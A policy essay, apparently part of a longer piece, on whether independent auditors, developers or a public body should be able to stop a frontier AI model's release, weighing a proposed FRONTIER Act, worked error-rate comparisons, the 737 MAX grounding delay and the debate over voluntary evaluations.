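The argument for letting auditors block a release is that they are often the first outsiders to understand a danger, and persuading someone else to act takes time. A developer can also ignore a private finding, or quote the favourable parts of a report to reassure customers. If the auditor could block the release, the developer would have to deal with the unfavourable parts first.

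One objection to letting auditors stop a model is that they would later have to audit their own decision. This authority would also put more pressure on them. A developer that might lose $100 million from a month's delay has a strong reason to lobby the auditor, threaten to sue it or find a more accommodating one. The auditor could respond by approving models too easily, or it could stop too many if it feared blame for a disaster more than it feared the developer.

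Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless victims could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This would protect careless verifiers as well as honest ones, leaving the loss of a licence as the main penalty. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That exception gives verifiers a reason to list every weakness they can think of, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

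The accuracy of the tests matters too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. An auditor's test flags 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, or 35 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. The table compares three ways of acting on these findings.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides and heeds one finding in five | 7 | 43 | 19 |
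| The auditor stops every model it flags | 35 | 15 | 95 |
| The auditor reports to a public body, which dismisses 80% of the false alarms and 20% of the real dangers | 28 | 22 | 19 |

Letting the auditor decide may be the right policy even though 73% of its stops are mistakes. If a stop does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous model does 10, the total harm is 456 when developers decide, 280 when the auditor decides, and 267 when the public body decides. Once releasing a dangerous model does more than about 12 times as much harm as a stop, the auditor does better than the public body because it lets fewer dangerous models through.

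However, this assumes that the auditor's judgment stays the same once it can stop a release. Suppose pressure from developers makes it flag only 50% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. It would then release 25 dangerous models and stop about 48 safe ones, which is worse than the public body on both counts, however the two errors are weighted. The choice therefore depends partly on whether auditors can resist pressure better than officials can.

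### When the auditor reports and a public body decides

Dividing the work this way seems the best of the three arrangements, because the auditor keeps its independence and the person who orders the stop answers to the public. Aviation already works roughly like this, but it has had a serious failure.

A regulator with an alarming risk estimate and clear authority to act may still not act in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency had the authority to ground the aircraft but let them keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The agency grounded the fleet three days later, after many other countries had done so.

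The FRONTIER Act would allow a similar failure. A verifier must refer an imminent danger to the secretary, but the bill sets no deadline for deciding whether to act and does not require the secretary to explain a refusal. The regular reports to Congress would cover the orders issued but need not mention referrals that the secretary turned down. State attorneys general could choose to receive the referrals, which would at least make them harder to hide. A better law would require the secretary to answer in writing within perhaps five days, with a copy to Congress.

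A public body can also stop too much, or use a stop as leverage in some other dispute. The Atlantic Council wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to do the safety reviews. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would enforce restrictions only when the center had made a written finding. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified a renewal. Under those rules, the government might still have shut down Fable 5, but Anthropic could have appealed a specific finding. The center is underfunded and has no confirmed director, so it would need to grow a lot to take on this role.

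Companies may also share less with an evaluator whose findings can lead to a stop. The Atlantic Council suggests that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. That helps determine which models to review, but the reviewer still needs candid employees and complete logs. Only a legal duty to give access, backed by penalties, would address that, and the FRONTIER Act includes such a duty.

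Lawmakers could also let a licensed auditor impose a very short hold, perhaps seven days, which would end unless the public body extended it. If a normal stop lasts ten weeks, holding all 130 flagged models for a week would add about 13 to the total cost of 267 in the example. The hold would be well worth it if it prevented even two dangerous releases while officials were still reading the file. Developers would put some pressure on auditors, but they would have less reason to fight a hold that lasts only a week.

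### Do voluntary evaluations mainly help developers?

Some people who worry about extinction from AI think that outside evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation protects the public only if somebody has to act on a bad result. Without such a rule, a developer can advertise a good result and release the model anyway after a bad one. Under voluntary testing, release is also the default, and outsiders have to prove that a model is dangerous, although many experts think developers should have to prove that it is safe. The critics add that evaluation attracts money and talented people who might otherwise have campaigned for binding laws, and that it makes those people dependent on the companies' goodwill.

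METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't identify any release that changed because of them, and evaluators have softened some of their wording to stay on good terms with developers.

Defenders of evaluation answer that lawmakers can hardly require audits that nobody knows how to perform. The FRONTIER Act depends on organisations being able to assess a frontier developer, and most people with relevant experience got it through voluntary work. The evaluators also didn't make release the default. A company may sell what it has built unless a law says otherwise, and anyone who wants to change that has to persuade legislators, which is easier with evidence. Britain's AISI says its evaluations are not meant to designate any system as safe.

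Defenders of voluntary audits are probably right that the work makes good laws easier to write, but their argument gets weaker each year that no law follows. It also doesn't address the complaint that audits can give the public false reassurance. A disclaimer deep in a technical report does little good if the launch announcement mentions only that independent experts tested the model.

Outside findings can help bring about a stop. Amazon's finding, for example, helped take Fable 5 offline within hours. But this case is a poor model for how audits should lead to a stop, because Amazon was not an independent auditor and its finding worked because officials chose to act on it.

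Evaluators could do more to avoid giving false reassurance. They could insist on approving any description of their work in a developer's announcements, and refuse to evaluate models for developers that have misquoted them. For most of the evaluations published in 2026, nobody would have had to act on a bad result, so evaluators could also state on the first page of each report who, if anyone, had that obligation.
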